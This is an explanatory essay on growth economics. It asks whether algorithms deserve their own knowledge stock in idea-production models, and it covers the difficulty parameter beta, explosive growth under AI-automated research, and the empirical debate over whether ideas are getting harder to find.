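# Algorithms as a separate knowledge sector in models of economic growth

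## How growth models explain the discovery of ideas

Growth theory is the branch of economics that explains why output per person rises over decades and centuries. Its main explanation is that people discover ideas, meaning designs, methods and formulas that get more output from the same workers and materials. Most models put all ideas into one stock. Some recent models keep a separate stock for algorithms, the step-by-step procedures that computers carry out, and allow algorithms to be easier to find than other ideas, partly because AI now helps to find them. Is it sound to separate algorithms from other ideas? Are algorithms actually easier to find? What would this mean for growth in the whole economy?

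Economists who model AI research start from the same equation for the discovery of ideas but disagree about how soon an economic explosion could occur. *Artificial Intelligence and the Discovery of New Ideas* (Almeida, Naudé and Sequeira, 2024) gives AI its own growth equation and concludes that an explosion is not imminent. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) links several research sectors and finds conditions under which one could occur within six years.

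### Why an idea is not like a machine

A good is nonrival if one person's use of it takes nothing away from anyone else's. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021) illustrates this by comparing computers with software. Making a million workers more productive with computers requires a million computers, but a programmer can write a spreadsheet program once and all of them can run it at the same time. Skills are rival, like machines. Teaching a second person to add takes as much work as teaching the first, and each person's skill is lost when they die.

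Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, gives the example of a firm that makes disk drives. Engineers spend 10,000 hours designing a 20-megabyte drive, and a factory with 100 workers then produces 100,000 drives a year. A second factory with another 100 workers doubles output with no new design work. If the engineers had instead spent 20,000 hours and designed a 30-megabyte drive, the firm could produce three times as much storage with twice the design work, factories and workers. Economists call this increasing returns to scale, and it occurs here because the firm can use the better design for every drive it makes.

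Output per person depends on the total stock of ideas, not ideas per person, because everyone can use the same idea at once. If a hundred workers share ten machines, each has a tenth of a machine, but every worker can use all of the same ten designs. In the simplest version of the theory, which *Growth and Ideas* (Jones 2004) sets out step by step, output per person equals A^σ times the share of people who make goods rather than do research. A is the stock of ideas, and σ (sigma) measures how strongly ideas raise output. If the share stays the same, output per person grows at σ times the growth rate of A, so explaining growth means explaining how A grows.

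### The idea production function

New ideas come from research, and researchers build on what others have already found. A patent can stop a competitor from selling a widget, but it cannot stop another inventor from reading the patent and learning from it. Growth models put research effort and existing knowledge into one equation, the idea production function:

growth rate of A = c × R^λ × A^(−β)

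R is research effort, for instance the number of researchers, or research spending divided by a researcher's wage. The constant c sets the units. A is an index of how productive the known ideas make people, rather than a count of discoveries.

The crowding parameter, λ (lambda), is the percentage rise in the flow of new ideas when research effort rises by 1% at a given moment. If λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the flow of new ideas. If λ is below 1, some researchers duplicate each other's work, so the flow less than doubles. At λ = 0.5, it rises by only about 41%.

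The difficulty parameter, β (beta), determines how fast research productivity falls as the stock A grows. Each time A doubles, the growth rate that a given research effort produces falls by a factor of 2^β. It halves if β = 1 and drops to less than an eighth of its previous level if β = 3.1.

β is easy to misread because it refers to percentage improvements. Many papers instead write the equation for the absolute amount of new knowledge, where the exponent on A is 1 − β, usually written φ (phi). Old ideas help researchers find new ones, which raises φ; economists call this "standing on shoulders". Researchers also tend to make the easy discoveries first, which lowers φ; economists call this "fishing out". When β is between 0 and 1, each researcher adds more to the stock of knowledge than earlier researchers did, but not enough to maintain the same percentage growth. When β is above 1, each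 researcher adds less than earlier researchers did.

What does this imply in the long run? A balanced growth path is one on which every stock grows at a constant rate. For the growth rate of A to stay constant, the rise in R^λ has to offset the fall in A^(−β) exactly. In growth rates:

λ × growth of R − β × growth of A = 0

growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of R = r × growth of R

The ratio r is the returns to research. The economy tends towards this path. If A grows faster than r times the growth rate of research effort, difficulty rises faster than effort can make up for it, and growth in A slows. If A grows more slowly than that, its growth picks up. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) treats r as central to the long-run behaviour of any growth model with this equation. It also notes that researchers have applied the equation to single technologies, such as computer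 hardware and farming, as well as to whole economies.

If β = 3.1, λ = 1 and research effort grows 4% a year, then r is 1/3.1, or about 0.32, and ideas grow about 1.3% a year. Research effort doubles roughly every 17 years, but the stock of ideas takes about 54 years to double, and research effort rises almost ninefold in that time. The 4% is illustrative, while the value of β matches an estimate for the United States by Nicholas Bloom and co-authors.

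If the number of researchers doubles overnight and then keeps growing at 4% a year, growth in ideas also doubles at first, to 2.6% a year. But because the stock of ideas now grows faster, the difficulty of adding to it also rises faster, and two thirds of the extra growth is gone after about 17 years. Eventually the stock is about 25% larger than it would otherwise have been and again grows at 1.3% a year. In this model, more researchers make people richer but don't permanently raise the growth rate.

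### Romer, Jones and the number of researchers

Romer's 1990 model has β = 0 and λ = 1. The growth rate of A is then proportional to research effort, which Romer measured by the researchers' human capital rather than their number. Constant effort therefore produces constant growth forever, and doubling effort once would permanently double the growth rate. Romer wrote that unbounded growth is "more like an assumption than a result of the model". He chose β = 0 partly because it kept the algebra simple, and partly because he saw no evidence in recent history that research opportunities were running out.

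If growth were proportional to research effort, it would speed up as the number of researchers rose. But in the United States, the number of people in research and development rose through the twentieth century while growth stayed at around 2% a year. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of the industrialised economies contradicts the prediction, and modified Romer's model to fit that record. In the modified version, which economists call a semi-endogenous growth model, β is positive. Research still produces the ideas, but the long-run growth rate depends on things outside the model, above all population growth.

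Almeida and colleagues discuss two studies that dispute the claim that ideas have become harder to find. Ang and Madsen used data on 26 countries from 1870 to 2010 to estimate φ at 0.98, which puts β close to zero. They attributed the absence of accelerating growth to product variety, because a bigger population makes more kinds of product and so spreads research more thinly. Klüppel and Knott put φ between 1.02 and 1.24 and suspect that firms and universities have come to organise research badly. Taken literally, their estimate makes β slightly negative, so growth should have sped up even with constant research effort. It did not, so bad organisation would need to have had a large effect.

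The number of researchers has long been rising, while technology growth has been steady or falling. From this, Trammell and Korinek (2023) infer in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* that φ has been below 1 and β therefore positive. That seems the simplest reading of the record, but it does not rule out Ang and Madsen's explanation that research effort per product never rose much.

If β is positive, research effort has to keep growing for ideas to grow at a constant rate. For some time it can grow without more people, as a larger share of the workforce moves into research and schooling improves. Jones calculated in 2021 that population growth explained only around 20% of US growth since 1950. Rising education, a better allocation of resources and more intensive research, including research abroad, accounted for the rest. But the share of people in research cannot pass 100%, and a longer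 education raises a researcher's productivity once, not every year. When these sources run out, research effort grows only as fast as the population. With r at 0.32 and population growing 1% a year, ideas grow at about 0.3% a year. The relevant population is roughly that of all research-producing countries, since a small country also uses ideas from elsewhere.

Machines could break this link. If software can do a researcher's work, research effort can grow without more people. Algorithms then matter both as ideas and because they determine how much research a given amount of computing hardware can do.

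### Algorithms and algorithmic efficiency

An algorithm is a procedure for getting from an input to an answer, and better algorithms use less computation. For example, a simple program for making a road atlas's distance chart for 100 towns works out the distance from every town to every other, which takes 9,900 calculations. A program that uses the fact that the distance from Leeds to York is the same as from York to Leeds can produce the same chart on the same computer with only 4,950. This doubles algorithmic efficiency, meaning output or capability per unit of computation, which is the usual measure of the algorithm stock, S. In models that separate S out, A stands for the traditional ideas that remain.

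Erdil and colleagues measured how much less computation newer versions of Stockfish, an open-source chess program, need to play as well as older ones. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines algorithmic efficiency in AI as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given capability. Training compute is the total calculation used to fit a model to its data. One simple measure is the time it takes to train a model to the level of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. By that measure, algorithmic progress cut the requirement 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Cunningham and colleagues caution that a fuller measure would include performance on downstream tasks and allow for gains that depend on a model's scale. Fast growth in S, even if measured perfectly, would not show that algorithms are easy to find, because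 S also grows fast when research effort does.

### Fading, exponential and explosive growth

Suppose research effort on algorithms stays constant, and choose units so that the constants drop out. The growth rate of S is then S^(−β). Multiplying by S gives the absolute change per unit of time:

dS/dt = S^(1−β)

Everything now depends on the sign of β. With S starting at 1, three values give these paths:

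| β | Path of S | S at t = 0.5 | S at t = 0.9 | S at t = 0.99 | Type of growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 + t | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.99 | Fading |
| 0 | e^t | 1.65 | 2.46 | 2.69 | Exponential |
| −1 | 1/(1 − t) | 2 | 10 | 100 | Explosive |

For any positive β, S rises without limit, but its percentage growth rate falls towards zero. The growth rate is constant only when β is exactly 0, which is Romer's case. When β is negative, the growth rate rises with the stock, and S reaches infinity at a finite date. Trammell and Korinek explain the finite date with an example in which β = −1. If the first doubling of S takes a year, the growth rate has doubled by the end of it, so the next doubling takes six months and the one after that three. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into two years.

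The table holds research effort constant, so growth is explosive only when β is negative. Cunningham and colleagues cite studies of industries from agriculture to semiconductors, and of software, in which research without further feedback falls well short of explosive growth. But suppose AI does the research, and the amount it can do rises in proportion to S. Then R^λ becomes S^λ, the growth rate of S becomes S^(λ−β), and growth is explosive whenever λ is greater than β, or equivalently whenever r exceeds 1, even if algorithms keep getting harder to find. More generally, growth in Cunningham and colleagues' model is explosive when a 1% rise in the stock of ideas raises the flow of new ideas by more than 1%, counting every feedback.

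No quantity in a real economy reaches infinity. The equation treats λ and β as constants, but Cunningham and colleagues point out that the strength of the feedback can change as the stock grows, so an acceleration may be temporary. In the 2025 revision of their review, Trammell and Korinek describe steady exponential growth as a recent anomaly, since world growth clearly accelerated with the Industrial Revolution, so steady growth is no safer as a default assumption.

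## What makes algorithms a separate kind of knowledge

An economist can give any group of ideas a letter and an equation of its own. Chemistry could have one, and so could the ideas that people had on a Tuesday. The Tuesday stock would exist and would grow, but a model that tracked it would predict nothing new. For the split between S and A to be worth making, algorithms have to meet a higher standard. A separate knowledge sector should have:

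1. Its own stock, which can rise while the other stock stands still.
2. Its own equation of growth, so that the model explains how the stock rises and the modeller does not simply choose its path.
3. Its own inputs, meaning people, money or computers whose amount can change without an equal change in the other sector.
4. Its own difficulty parameter, which may differ from the other sector's.

Algorithms and traditional ideas then each have an idea production function:

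growth rate of S = c_S × R_S^λ_S × S^(−β_S)

growth rate of A = c_A × R_A^λ_A × A^(−β_A)

R_S is research effort on algorithms and R_A is effort on everything else. Davidson and colleagues, for example, treat software research as a separate sector.

### When the split adds nothing

Suppose that λ and β are the same in both sectors, β is positive, and research effort always grows by the same percentage in both, as it would for Tuesday ideas and the rest. If S starts out small compared with A, it grows faster for a while, because S^(−β) is larger. Eventually S settles at a constant multiple of A, say k × A. Output per person depends on both stocks through A^σ_A × S^σ_S, and with S = kA this becomes:

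k^σ_S × A^(σ_A + σ_S)

Since k^σ_S is a constant, this is the one-sector model again, with σ equal to σ_A + σ_S.

The same collapse occurs in an older model with two kinds of research. Li (1999), in *Endogenous vs. Semi-endogenous Growth in a Two-R&D-Sector Model*, distinguishes inventing new products, such as the laser, from improving existing ones, for instance by adapting the laser for surgery. Each kind of research has its own workers and draws on both stocks of knowledge. For steady growth, each kind has to satisfy a condition of this form:

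population growth = a × growth of variety + b × growth of quality

The weights a and b measure how much harder research becomes as each stock grows. If the weights differ between the two kinds of research, the two equations determine both growth rates, and each rate is proportional to population growth. But if all the weights are 0.5 and population grows 1% a year, both equations reduce to the same condition, that the two growth rates add up to 2%. Output per person depends only on that sum, so it grows as it would in a one-sector model.

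Li's main result is that long-run growth usually still depends on population growth when there are two research sectors. Policy can change the long-run rate only if the two kinds of research have identical weights while a and b differ, which would be a coincidence. In *Growth and scale effects*, Li (2002) finds that adding more kinds of research strengthens this conclusion. A separate algorithm sector therefore does not permanently raise growth unless something else also changes, such as machines taking over the research.

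Do different difficulty parameters make the split useful? Not by themselves. Take β_S = 1 and β_A = 3, with λ = 1 in both sectors and σ_A = σ_S = 0.5. These numbers are only for illustration. Long-run growth then depends on research effort as follows:

| Growth of effort on algorithms | Growth of effort on traditional ideas | Growth of S | Growth of A | Growth of output per person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
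| 4% | 4% | 4% | 1.3% | 2.7% |
| 8% | 4% | 8% | 1.3% | 4.7% |
| 4% | 8% | 4% | 2.7% | 3.3% |

A one-sector model with β = 1.5 and σ = 1 also gives 2.7% when both efforts grow at 4%. If the two efforts start out equal, total research effort follows the same path in the other two cases, whether the faster growth is in algorithms or in traditional ideas, so a one-sector model predicts the same growth for both. Separating the sectors matters when research effort changes differently in each and the sectors respond differently to it.

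There is a good case for giving algorithms their own inputs in a growth model. Researchers test new algorithms by running them on computers, so cheaper chips and better software raise R_S directly. They help much less with a clinical trial, which still has to wait for the patients. Whether β_S is lower than β_A is an empirical question, so a two-sector model should allow for either answer.

### Earlier models with several research sectors

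Economists divided research by industry long before they treated algorithms as a separate sector. *Research and Productivity Growth Across Industries* (Ngai and Samaniego, 2008) gives every industry its own knowledge stock and its own equation for how that stock grows. Firms hire labour and capital for research and build on their own earlier knowledge and their competitors'. The more strongly new knowledge builds on old, the lower the industry's β. Ngai and Samaniego concluded that differences in how strongly new knowledge builds on old were the main reason why productivity grows faster in some industries than in others.

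Ngai and Samaniego later revised their explanation. *Accounting for Research and Productivity Growth Across Industries* (2011) let more of the parameters differ between industries, calibrated the model to US data, and found that the dominant factor was diminishing returns to research activity, which correspond to a low λ. A different growth rate in algorithms would therefore not be enough to show that they have their own β. Long-run growth depends on the ratio λ/β, so a sector can grow fast because its ideas stay easy to find (a low β) or because its researchers get in each other's way less (a high λ).

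The 2008 version also used patent citations to trace the sources of knowledge, and found large spillovers within industries but fairly weak ones between them. Liu and Ma (2021), in *Innovation Networks and R&D Allocation*, give the links between fields a much larger role. They built a network from the citations in more than 36 million patents, covering 131 classes of technology. In their model, scientists add to their own field's stock of knowledge, and they are more productive when the fields they draw on have advanced.

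Innovation might rise in two fields that cite each other because of a shared cause, rather than because knowledge flows between them. To address this, Liu and Ma used tax changes that made research cheaper in some fields than in others. Innovation in a field rose after innovation in the fields it cites, but not after innovation in the fields that cite it, as expected if knowledge flows from cited fields to citing ones. Computing, semiconductors and medical science were among the most central fields.

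These findings are compatible if most knowledge stays in its own industry while a few fields supply knowledge to many others. Liu and Ma's computing class is broader than algorithms, but its position in the network suggests that S is linked to other knowledge stocks even though it is separate from them. Davidson and colleagues build on the same idea by letting research in one sector raise the productivity of research in others.

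### AI without an algorithm sector

Most growth models with AI represent it as something other than a separate stock of algorithms, and how they represent it determines which questions are easy to study and which are impossible.

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, keeps a single stock of ideas but changes who does the research. It divides research into tasks, such as ordering supplies, analysing data and sequencing genomes. Machines do a share f of the tasks and people do the rest. The tasks are poor substitutes for one another, so the scarcest ones limit total research output. As machines become plentiful, the scarcest tasks are the ones people still do.

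If f rises once and then stays put, the stock of ideas ends up larger than it would have been, but its long-run growth rate does not change as long as β is positive. Continuing automation is different. If machines take over a constant percentage of the remaining tasks each year, even a fixed number of researchers can concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks. With λ = 1, long-run growth is:

growth of A = (growth in the number of researchers + gain from automation) / β

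For example, with β = 0.5 and 1% more researchers each year, ideas grow 2% a year without automation. Suppose machines also take over 0.5% of the remaining tasks each year, and the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one task can replace another, is 0.5. The gain from automation is then 1% a year, equal to the growth in researchers, so the growth of ideas doubles to 4%. The formula holds only if machines stay plentiful relative to researchers, which a β below 1 ensures.

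Aghion and colleagues also find that growth is explosive if machines do all of the research and β is below 1. If the elasticity is exactly 1, partial automation can be enough. In their example, machines do half the tasks in research and half in goods production, β is 0.5, and growth is explosive when σ is above 0.5.

This is a good framework for asking which human tasks will become bottlenecks. It does not model progress in AI itself, because the modeller chooses how f rises over time and no research in the model affects it. Aghion and colleagues considered explaining automation through research effort, at least for the production of goods, but judged that economists did not yet know enough to choose the assumptions. The framework also leaves out efficiency, because f does not change when a new program does an already automated task with a tenth of the computation.

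*Finding Needles in Haystacks* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2018) treats discovery as a search for useful combinations of existing ideas. Someone who knows 10 ideas can combine them in 1,024 ways, counting single ideas and the empty combination, and someone who knows 20 can combine them in more than a million. Nearly all of these combinations are useless, and AI helps researchers by predicting which are worth trying.

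The effect on growth depends on which part of the search AI improves. Tools that find relevant papers let each researcher use more of what others know, which lowers β in the long run. If β falls from 0.5 to 0.4 while the number of researchers grows 1% a year, growth rises permanently from 2% to 2.5%. AI that raises the constant c speeds up discovery only for a time. AI that can search more of the possible combinations also has a temporary effect, but only because Agrawal and colleagues assume that the number of combinations eventually overwhelms any search technology. If even a small part of the improvement in search lasted forever, growth would eventually accelerate without limit.

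Their model can therefore represent a better search engine for papers and a better predictor of molecules as different improvements, which is impossible with a single number S. But AI improves in their model without using any researchers, so the model cannot be used to study whether AI gets harder to improve.

*Growth in AI Knowledge* (Gans, 2025) models AI as filling gaps between known points. For instance, if chemists have measured a reaction at 20 and 40 degrees, AI might estimate the result at 30. In the model, AI that can fill only narrow gaps encourages researchers to choose incremental projects, while AI that can fill wide gaps encourages them to explore distant questions, which raises long-run growth.

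Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026), in *Bridging Distant Ideas*, summarize this paper and a companion paper by Gans less optimistically, saying that very capable AI can also slow growth because exploration leaves knowledge more thinly spread. In their own model, competition also matters. AI makes distant ideas easier to combine, but it also helps rivals replace an invention sooner, and beyond some level of automation firms may return to small improvements. These models address the direction of research, which S and its equation leave out. Modeling the cost of improving AI would require more than a measure of its ability to connect distant ideas.

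Mi, Xie and colleagues (2026) do give AI a level of its own in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brain*. They assume that AI condenses existing knowledge and that people use the condensed version to invent things. Researchers lack material when there is too little knowledge and cannot absorb it all when there is too much. AI eases that burden but also discards some knowledge that would have been useful. In a middle range, which they call the AI trap, faster AI progress makes each researcher less productive.

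Even so, faster AI progress always raises long-run growth in this model. In balanced growth the amount of condensed knowledge stays constant, so the stock of knowledge can grow only as fast as AI's ability to condense it. But Mi and colleagues take the growth rate of AI as given. They model AI as a separate stock with a very simple equation that has no research inputs and no β. A model like this can show how faster AI progress would affect human research, but not whether that progress will be hard to achieve.

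Growiec, Jabłońska and Parteka (2024), in *Hardware and Software*, redraw the map of the whole economy. Hardware is anything that performs physical action, including muscles, machines and computers. Software is anything that supplies instructions, whether a person's thinking or a computer program. Production needs both. The two kinds of software are:

human cognitive work = A × average skill × number of workers

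digital software = A × algorithmic skill × computing hardware

Both use the same stock of technological knowledge, A. Algorithmic skill measures how well programs carry out the tasks in that stock, and it has a ceiling because no program can do better than the best possible code for a task. In this framework, digital software grows along with the stock of computers. Algorithms, however, cannot keep growing faster than other ideas, because only the shared stock is left to grow once algorithmic skill nears its ceiling.

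The split also depends on how broadly "algorithm" is defined. Growiec and colleagues regard all technology as a collection of instructions, so a bread recipe counts as code just as a sorting program does. Under that definition, every idea is an algorithm and no ideas are left for A. A two-sector model needs the narrower definition, in which an algorithm is a procedure that computers carry out.

### Where the boundary runs

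The fast Fourier transform, which splits a signal such as a sound recording into its frequencies, is easy to classify. For n data points, the direct method takes roughly n² steps and the fast one roughly n × log₂ n. With about a million points, the fast method takes 21 million steps instead of 1.1 trillion. It gives the same result with about 50,000 times less computation, so it belongs in S. It is also a piece of mathematics, but that doesn't make it part of A. Neither does its use in medical scanners, which benefit from an advance in algorithms when they produce images.

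Most large language models now use the transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017. It belongs in S too, but its contribution is harder to measure. The design suits chips that do many calculations at once, and it would have been far less useful on the computers of 1990. A modeller can put the design in S and the chips in H, the quality of hardware, but some of the gain comes from using them together.

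A protein-structure predictor such as AlphaFold2 contributes to both kinds of knowledge. The program is an algorithm, but the protein shapes it predicts are facts about biology, and they belong in A just as they would if a laboratory had measured them. Bazzichi and colleagues describe a study by Hill and Stein, who found that after AlphaFold2 appeared, basic research increased on proteins whose structure had been unknown, relative to proteins whose structure was already known. In a two-sector model, this is a spillover from S to A.

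Atomwise, one of Agrawal and colleagues' examples, uses AI to predict which molecules might make safe and effective drugs. Its prediction program belongs in S. A drug found with the program's help belongs in A, because the molecule works in the body without any computer. AI's help in finding the drug is an input in the equation for A, either as extra research effort or as a spillover.

Knowledge belongs in S if it is an algorithm, whether people or AI found it. The fast Fourier transform, which people found without AI, and a faster sorting program written by AI both belong in S. A drug found with AI's help belongs in A. If a modeller put every AI-assisted discovery into S, S would grow quickly wherever AI was good at research, and the claim that algorithms are easier to find would be true more or less by definition.

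The boundary is somewhat blurry. When a chemical plant automates a recipe, the recipe becomes part of a computer program, though the chemistry stays the same. The sensible choice is probably to leave the chemistry in A and count only improvements in the control program as growth in S, but careful economists could divide the gains differently.

### Are algorithms already in the productivity figures?

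Economists usually measure the growth of ideas through productivity growth, the part of output growth that increases in labour and capital do not explain. If a better routing algorithm lets a delivery firm carry more parcels with the same vans and drivers, measured productivity rises. Measured productivity therefore already includes algorithms, so someone who uses it to estimate the stock of ideas, A, and then adds a separate stock of algorithms, S, counts the routing algorithm twice.

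Some of the gains may instead be in the capital figures. Growiec and colleagues separate software from other investment in US data for 1968 to 2019 and find that software accumulation contributed more to growth than anything except human capital. They also count better machines as more capital, not as technological progress. If a firm's spending on the routing program is already in the capital stock, adding the program's full effect through S would again be double counting.

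The reply is that A in a two-sector model should be only what remains after subtracting the contribution of algorithms:

growth of measured productivity = σ_A × growth of A + σ_S × growth of S

This removes the double counting, provided that S covers only gains that the capital figures leave out. But estimates for all ideas together then no longer apply to A. Suppose productivity grows 1.3% a year, research effort grows 4%, and λ and σ_A are both 1. Treating all ideas as one stock gives a β of about 3.1, as before. If algorithms account for 0.3 percentage points of the growth, traditional ideas grow only 1% a year, and their β is 4. Adding S while keeping β at 3.1 would therefore understate how hard traditional ideas are to find.

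Total research effort also includes people who were working on algorithms, so their effort has to be separated out. If effort on traditional ideas grew by only 3% a year, β for those ideas would be 3, slightly lower than the estimate for all ideas together.

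## What it means for ideas to be easier to find

Someone who says that algorithms are easier to find than other ideas could be making any of three claims about the idea production function:

- Algorithm research has a larger constant c. With the same effort and the same stock of knowledge, it brings a bigger percentage improvement.
- Algorithm research has a smaller β. Its productivity falls less with each improvement.
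- Research effort on algorithms is growing faster. Strictly speaking, this doesn't make algorithms any easier to find. There are just more people and computers looking for them.

Any of these can make S grow faster than A for a while, but they have very different consequences later.

### A tenfold rise in research productivity

If research effort and the stock of ideas both grow 4% a year in a sector with β = 1 and λ = 1, raising c tenfold overnight makes researchers ten times as productive and lifts the stock's growth to 40% a year. That growth then fades, as it did when the number of researchers doubled overnight, to about 10% after ten years and 6% after 25. Eventually the stock is ten times as large as it would otherwise have been, and it again grows 4% a year.

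With other values of β, the stock ends up larger by a factor of 10^(1/β), which is about 2.1 if β = 3.1 and 100,000 if β = 0.2. A larger c can therefore greatly raise the level of technology without changing its long-run growth rate.

Compare this with the other two changes. In each row the stock starts at 1:

| Change | Growth at first | Long-run growth | Stock after 20 years | Stock after 50 years | Stock after 100 years |
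| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4% | 4% | 2.2 | 7.4 | 55 |
| c rises tenfold | 40% | 4% | 13 | 65 | 537 |
| β falls from 1 to 0.5 | 4% | 8% | 2.6 | 18 | 773 |
| Effort grows 8% a year | 4% | 8% | 3.0 | 28 | 1,491 |

Only a smaller β or faster-growing effort changes long-run growth, but the sector with the larger c stays ahead of the one with faster-growing effort for 74 years and of the one with the smaller β for 90. Someone interested in the next few decades should probably give c more weight than growth theorists usually do.

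Faster growth of effort is also the hardest of the three to sustain. If research effort grows 8% a year, after a century it must be almost 3,000 times its original level, compared with 55 times at 4%. Jones points to one source of research effort that is still partly unused, the talented people who never became researchers because China and India were poor or because barriers discouraged women from inventing. Bringing them into research would raise growth temporarily, but it would not lower β.

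### A doubling of what?

The number of transistors on a computer chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, a regularity known as Moore's law. This is growth of 35% a year. An engineer could also measure progress by the width of a transistor. Halving the width fits four times as many transistors into the same area, so progress by this measure is half as fast, about 17% a year. This makes β twice as high, even though the researchers and their discoveries are the same.

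If one index equals another raised to the power k, its growth rate is k times as high and its β is 1/k times as high. The choice of index can therefore make a positive β nearly any other positive number, but it cannot make it negative. A β of 0.2 in one sector and 3 in another may reflect a difference in the indexes used.

Doubling algorithmic efficiency halves the computation a task needs, whereas doubling productivity gives everyone twice the output from the same labour and capital. If a firm spends 1% of its budget on computing, doubling the efficiency of its algorithms cuts its costs by about 0.5%, unless it finds a use for more computation.

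Algorithms and traditional ideas can be compared by their effect on total output, which is σ_S × growth of S for algorithms and σ_A × growth of A for traditional ideas. Dividing each β by its σ converts it to units of output. Suppose β_S is 0.5 and a 1% rise in S raises output by only 0.05%, so σ_S is 0.05. The converted β is then 10 for algorithms, compared with 3.1 for traditional ideas if σ_A = 1 and β_A = 3.1. In this example, algorithms are easier to improve than traditional ideas when each is measured in its own units, but harder when both are measured by output. Cost also matters, because 1% more research effort costs much less in a small sector than in a large one.

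### Chips, crops and the whole economy

The best-known estimates of β come from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They define research productivity as the growth rate that a unit of research effort produces. To measure effort, they divide research spending by the wage of highly educated workers, which gives the number of such people the money could have hired. They then obtain β from the data in one step:

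β = annual fall in research productivity / annual growth of the stock

For chips, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" adds up the research spending of several dozen semiconductor firms and equipment makers. Research effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014 while chip density kept growing at 35% a year, so research productivity fell 18-fold, or 6.8% a year. Dividing 6.8 by 35 gives a β of about 0.2.

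According to the 2017 working version, research effort in the US economy as a whole has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, and research productivity has fallen 41-fold. Most of that fall comes from the rise in effort, and the rest from slower productivity growth. Dividing the fall in research productivity, about 5% a year, by productivity growth of about 1.5% gives a β of more than 3 (3.4 in the working version and 3.1 in the published article). The spending series behind the estimate includes software, books, music and films, so 3.1 is not an estimate for traditional ideas alone.

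The estimates vary widely:

| Sector | Measure of progress | Annual fall in research productivity | β |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole US economy | Productivity | About 5% | 3.1 |
| Computer chips | Transistors per chip | 6.8% | 0.2 |
| Semiconductor industry | Productivity | 3.2% to 6.1% | 0.4 |
| Corn | Yield per acre | 6.2% to 9.9% | 4.5 to 7.2 |
| Soybeans | Yield per acre | 4.4% to 7.3% | 3.8 to 6.3 |
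| Wheat | Yield per acre | 3.3% to 6.1% | 3.7 to 6.8 |
| Cotton | Yield per acre | −1.3% to 3.4% | −0.9 to 2.5 |
| Listed US firms | Sales, market value, employment or sales per worker | 4.5% to 14.5% | 0.9 to 1.8 |

The lower figures for crops count research on crop protection, such as pesticides, as well as research on seeds. For cotton, including crop protection changes the sign of β. The resulting β of −0.9 probably means that these estimates are rough, since taken literally it implies that a constant number of researchers could make cotton yields grow explosively.

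Research productivity has fallen faster in chips than in the economy as a whole, yet chips have a far lower β. Bloom and colleagues explain this by demand for better chips, which grew so quickly that firms kept adding researchers. Research effort grew fast enough to push research productivity down even though each improvement made the next only slightly harder.

All these values assume λ = 1. Bloom and colleagues argue that their measure of effort already allows for less talented recruits, since such people earn less, and that economists don't agree on any other value. As a check, they also tried λ = 3/4. Research productivity in chips then falls 5.1% a year, which implies a β of about 0.15, but the returns to research, λ/β, stay at about 5. A much more precise estimate of this ratio can therefore be made from the chip data than of either parameter alone.

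### How much of the gap is real?

Counting researchers differently does not appear to close the gap between chips and the rest of the economy. If only Intel's research is counted, research productivity falls 347-fold instead of 18-fold, but β is still only about 0.4. A recalculation on the blog Nintil leaves out chip designers and counts only the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and the firms that supply chip-making equipment. By that count, research effort rose about eightfold from 1995 to 2015, and β is about 0.3 if density doubled every two years over that period.

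The choice of units matters far more. The two semiconductor values, 0.2 and 0.4, describe much the same research. They differ mainly because the industry's productivity grew much more slowly than the number of transistors on a chip.

The β of 0.2 for chips rises above the whole economy's 3.1 when it is converted into units of national output. For the two to be equal in those units, a 1% rise in chip density would have to raise national productivity by about 0.065%. With density growing 35% a year, chips alone would then have added about 2.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth, which is more than the total. Their true effect on measured productivity must be smaller, so their β must be higher. This doesn't make chips a poor investment, because some of their benefit is counted in the capital figures instead, and chip research uses only a small part of the country's researchers. But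 comparing 0.2 for one sector with 3.1 for another in a model has little meaning unless each sector also has a σ that fits its units.

Bloom and colleagues define ideas so that a constant flow of them produces constant percentage growth, and remark that a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" Life expectancy in the United States has risen by a roughly constant 1.8 years per decade, so for medicine they count years of life saved instead of percentage growth, and give no β.

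In the medical data, cancer research became more productive until the mid-1980s and less productive afterward. Each published clinical trial was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, but just over one by 2006. β may therefore be negative while a field is young and positive later. If so, comparing a young field with an old one partly measures the difference in their ages.

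### Do patents contradict the estimates?

In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) object that Bloom and colleagues infer ideas from growth, assuming that the two move together one for one, and never observe ideas directly. Their method therefore treats disappointing growth as evidence that ideas are harder to find, even when it has another cause, such as regulation or weak competition. The method can also be made to fit any data by choosing a new β for each sector and period.

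To study ideas more directly, Fort and colleagues matched US patents to Census Bureau records of all private firms with employees from 1977 to 2021. They then looked for four things that people might mean by "harder to find":

1. Fewer patents per research dollar. The ratio rose.
2. A smaller response when a firm spends more on research. In the 1970s, doubling a firm's research spending went with about 20% more patents. By the 2010s it went with almost 40% more.
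3. A general decline in patenting among firms that spend the same on research. Only two of 18 statistical specifications had a significant decline.
4. A weaker link between a firm's patents and its growth. The link held steady, and was strongest in the later years.

Breakthrough patents per research dollar have tripled since 1977, according to Asterisk, a magazine that described the 2025 version of the study. A breakthrough is a patent whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. This is evidence against the worry that patents have become more trivial. However, the stock market value of the average patent has fallen, which could mean either that the ideas are worth less or that firms find it harder to profit from good ones.

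Measured research productivity also depends on which firms are sampled. Bloom and colleagues found that it fell in more than 85% of their sample of listed firms. Fort and colleagues found that patents per research dollar also fell among listed firms but rose across all firms. Manufacturers' share of breakthrough patents dropped from 73% to 12% over the period, so older samples made up mostly of manufacturers miss much of the new research.

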